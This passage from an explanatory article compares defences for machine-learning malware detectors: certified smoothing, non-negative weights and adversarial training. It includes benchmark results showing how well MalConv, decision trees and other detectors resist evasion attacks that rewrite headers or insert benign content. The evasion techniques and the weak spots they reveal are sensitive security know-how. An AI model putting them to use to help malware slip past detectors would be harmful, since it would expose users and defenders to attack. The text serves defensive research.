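|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights after max pooling | New windows at the end of a file | None |
| Monotone function of counts | Anything that only raises the counts | None |
| Vote over separate pieces | Overwritten or added bytes | Set by the margin of the vote |
| Vote over copies with deleted bytes | Replaced, deleted or inserted bytes | About 128 bytes for MalConv |
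| Vote over altered features | Changes to feature values | A distance between features, not a number of bytes |

The guarantees are complementary because smoothing protects some files against small changes of almost any kind, while non-negative weights protect every detected file against one kind of change, however large.

### Training on attacked files

Adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data, gives no guarantee but can reduce evasion considerably. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested it in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* on a detector that adapts to new malware every month. Before adversarial training, an attack that directly changed the detector's input features always succeeded, and one that rearranged the program's control flow succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively,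 but training against one attack did not protect the detector from the other.

### Thirty detectors on the same data

Most of these results come from different files, thresholds and attacks, so they are weak evidence about which defence is best. The 30 detectors that Ponte and colleagues trained on the same files are easier to compare. To measure robustness, the researchers altered 5,000 unpacked malicious programs in three ways: rewriting the DOS header, inserting content before the first section, and adding up to 50 sections from benign programs. The attacker could query the detector up to 500 times per file and saw only its output.

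Their robustness score combines all the attacks. Let $d_i$ be the number of bytes that an attack changed or inserted in altered file $i$, $d_{\max}$ the largest such number in the benchmark, and $N$ the number of altered files. They add up the share of files that the detector still flags within each limit on $d$. As they define it, the result equals

$$R = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i\ \text{flagged}} \Big(1 - \frac{d_i}{d_{\max}}\Big)$$

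A detector gets almost full credit for catching a file with a few altered bytes and very little for catching one with megabytes of added content. Even a detector that caught everything would score below 1, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of attacks failed.

| Detector | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, six smoothed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER's features | 0.80 | none tested |
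| BBDnn, which reads the first 100 KB | 0.79 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| MalConv | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| NGramConv, which looks for short byte sequences | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.15 |
| AvastStyleConv, a deeper network | 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

Five of the six smoothed versions of MalConv scored between 0.11 and 0.14. Smoothing helped the deeper network and most versions of NGramConv, but it made MalConv and BBDnn less robust. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the added benign sections reduce robustness because many of the small parts of a file that the detector votes on may contain only benign content. These attacks add far more content than any certificate covers.

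The smoothed detectors also had an easier test. Attacking them directly would have taken too much computing time, so the researchers tested them only on files altered to fool other detectors. A direct attack would probably have lowered their scores further. However, the detectors that vote over random copies were at a disadvantage in one respect, because limited memory forced the researchers to shorten their files.

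Another reason to be cautious about BBDnn's 0.79 is that the network reads only the first 100 KB of each file, and much of the added content lay beyond that. An attacker who knew this could concentrate on the first 100 KB.

Smoothing with random copies is also slow. The published speed scores imply that the two versions of MalConv that use it took about 1.7 and 2.4 seconds per file on an ordinary processor, compared with about 0.02 seconds for MalConv itself. Versions that split a file into separate pieces were much faster, and some were faster than the original MalConv.

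The decision trees had the best robustness score and the best overall score, which also covers accuracy, performance on later files and speed. They have no guarantee of robustness, and attackers have evaded similar trees by adding benign content. But even without a constraint on what counts as benign evidence, the trees did far better than MalConv against the same attacks.

None of the 30 detectors had non-negative weights. The benchmark sets thresholds at a false positive rate of 1% wherever the design allows, so adding a correctly built non-negative MalConv would show how much malware it still catches at that rate.
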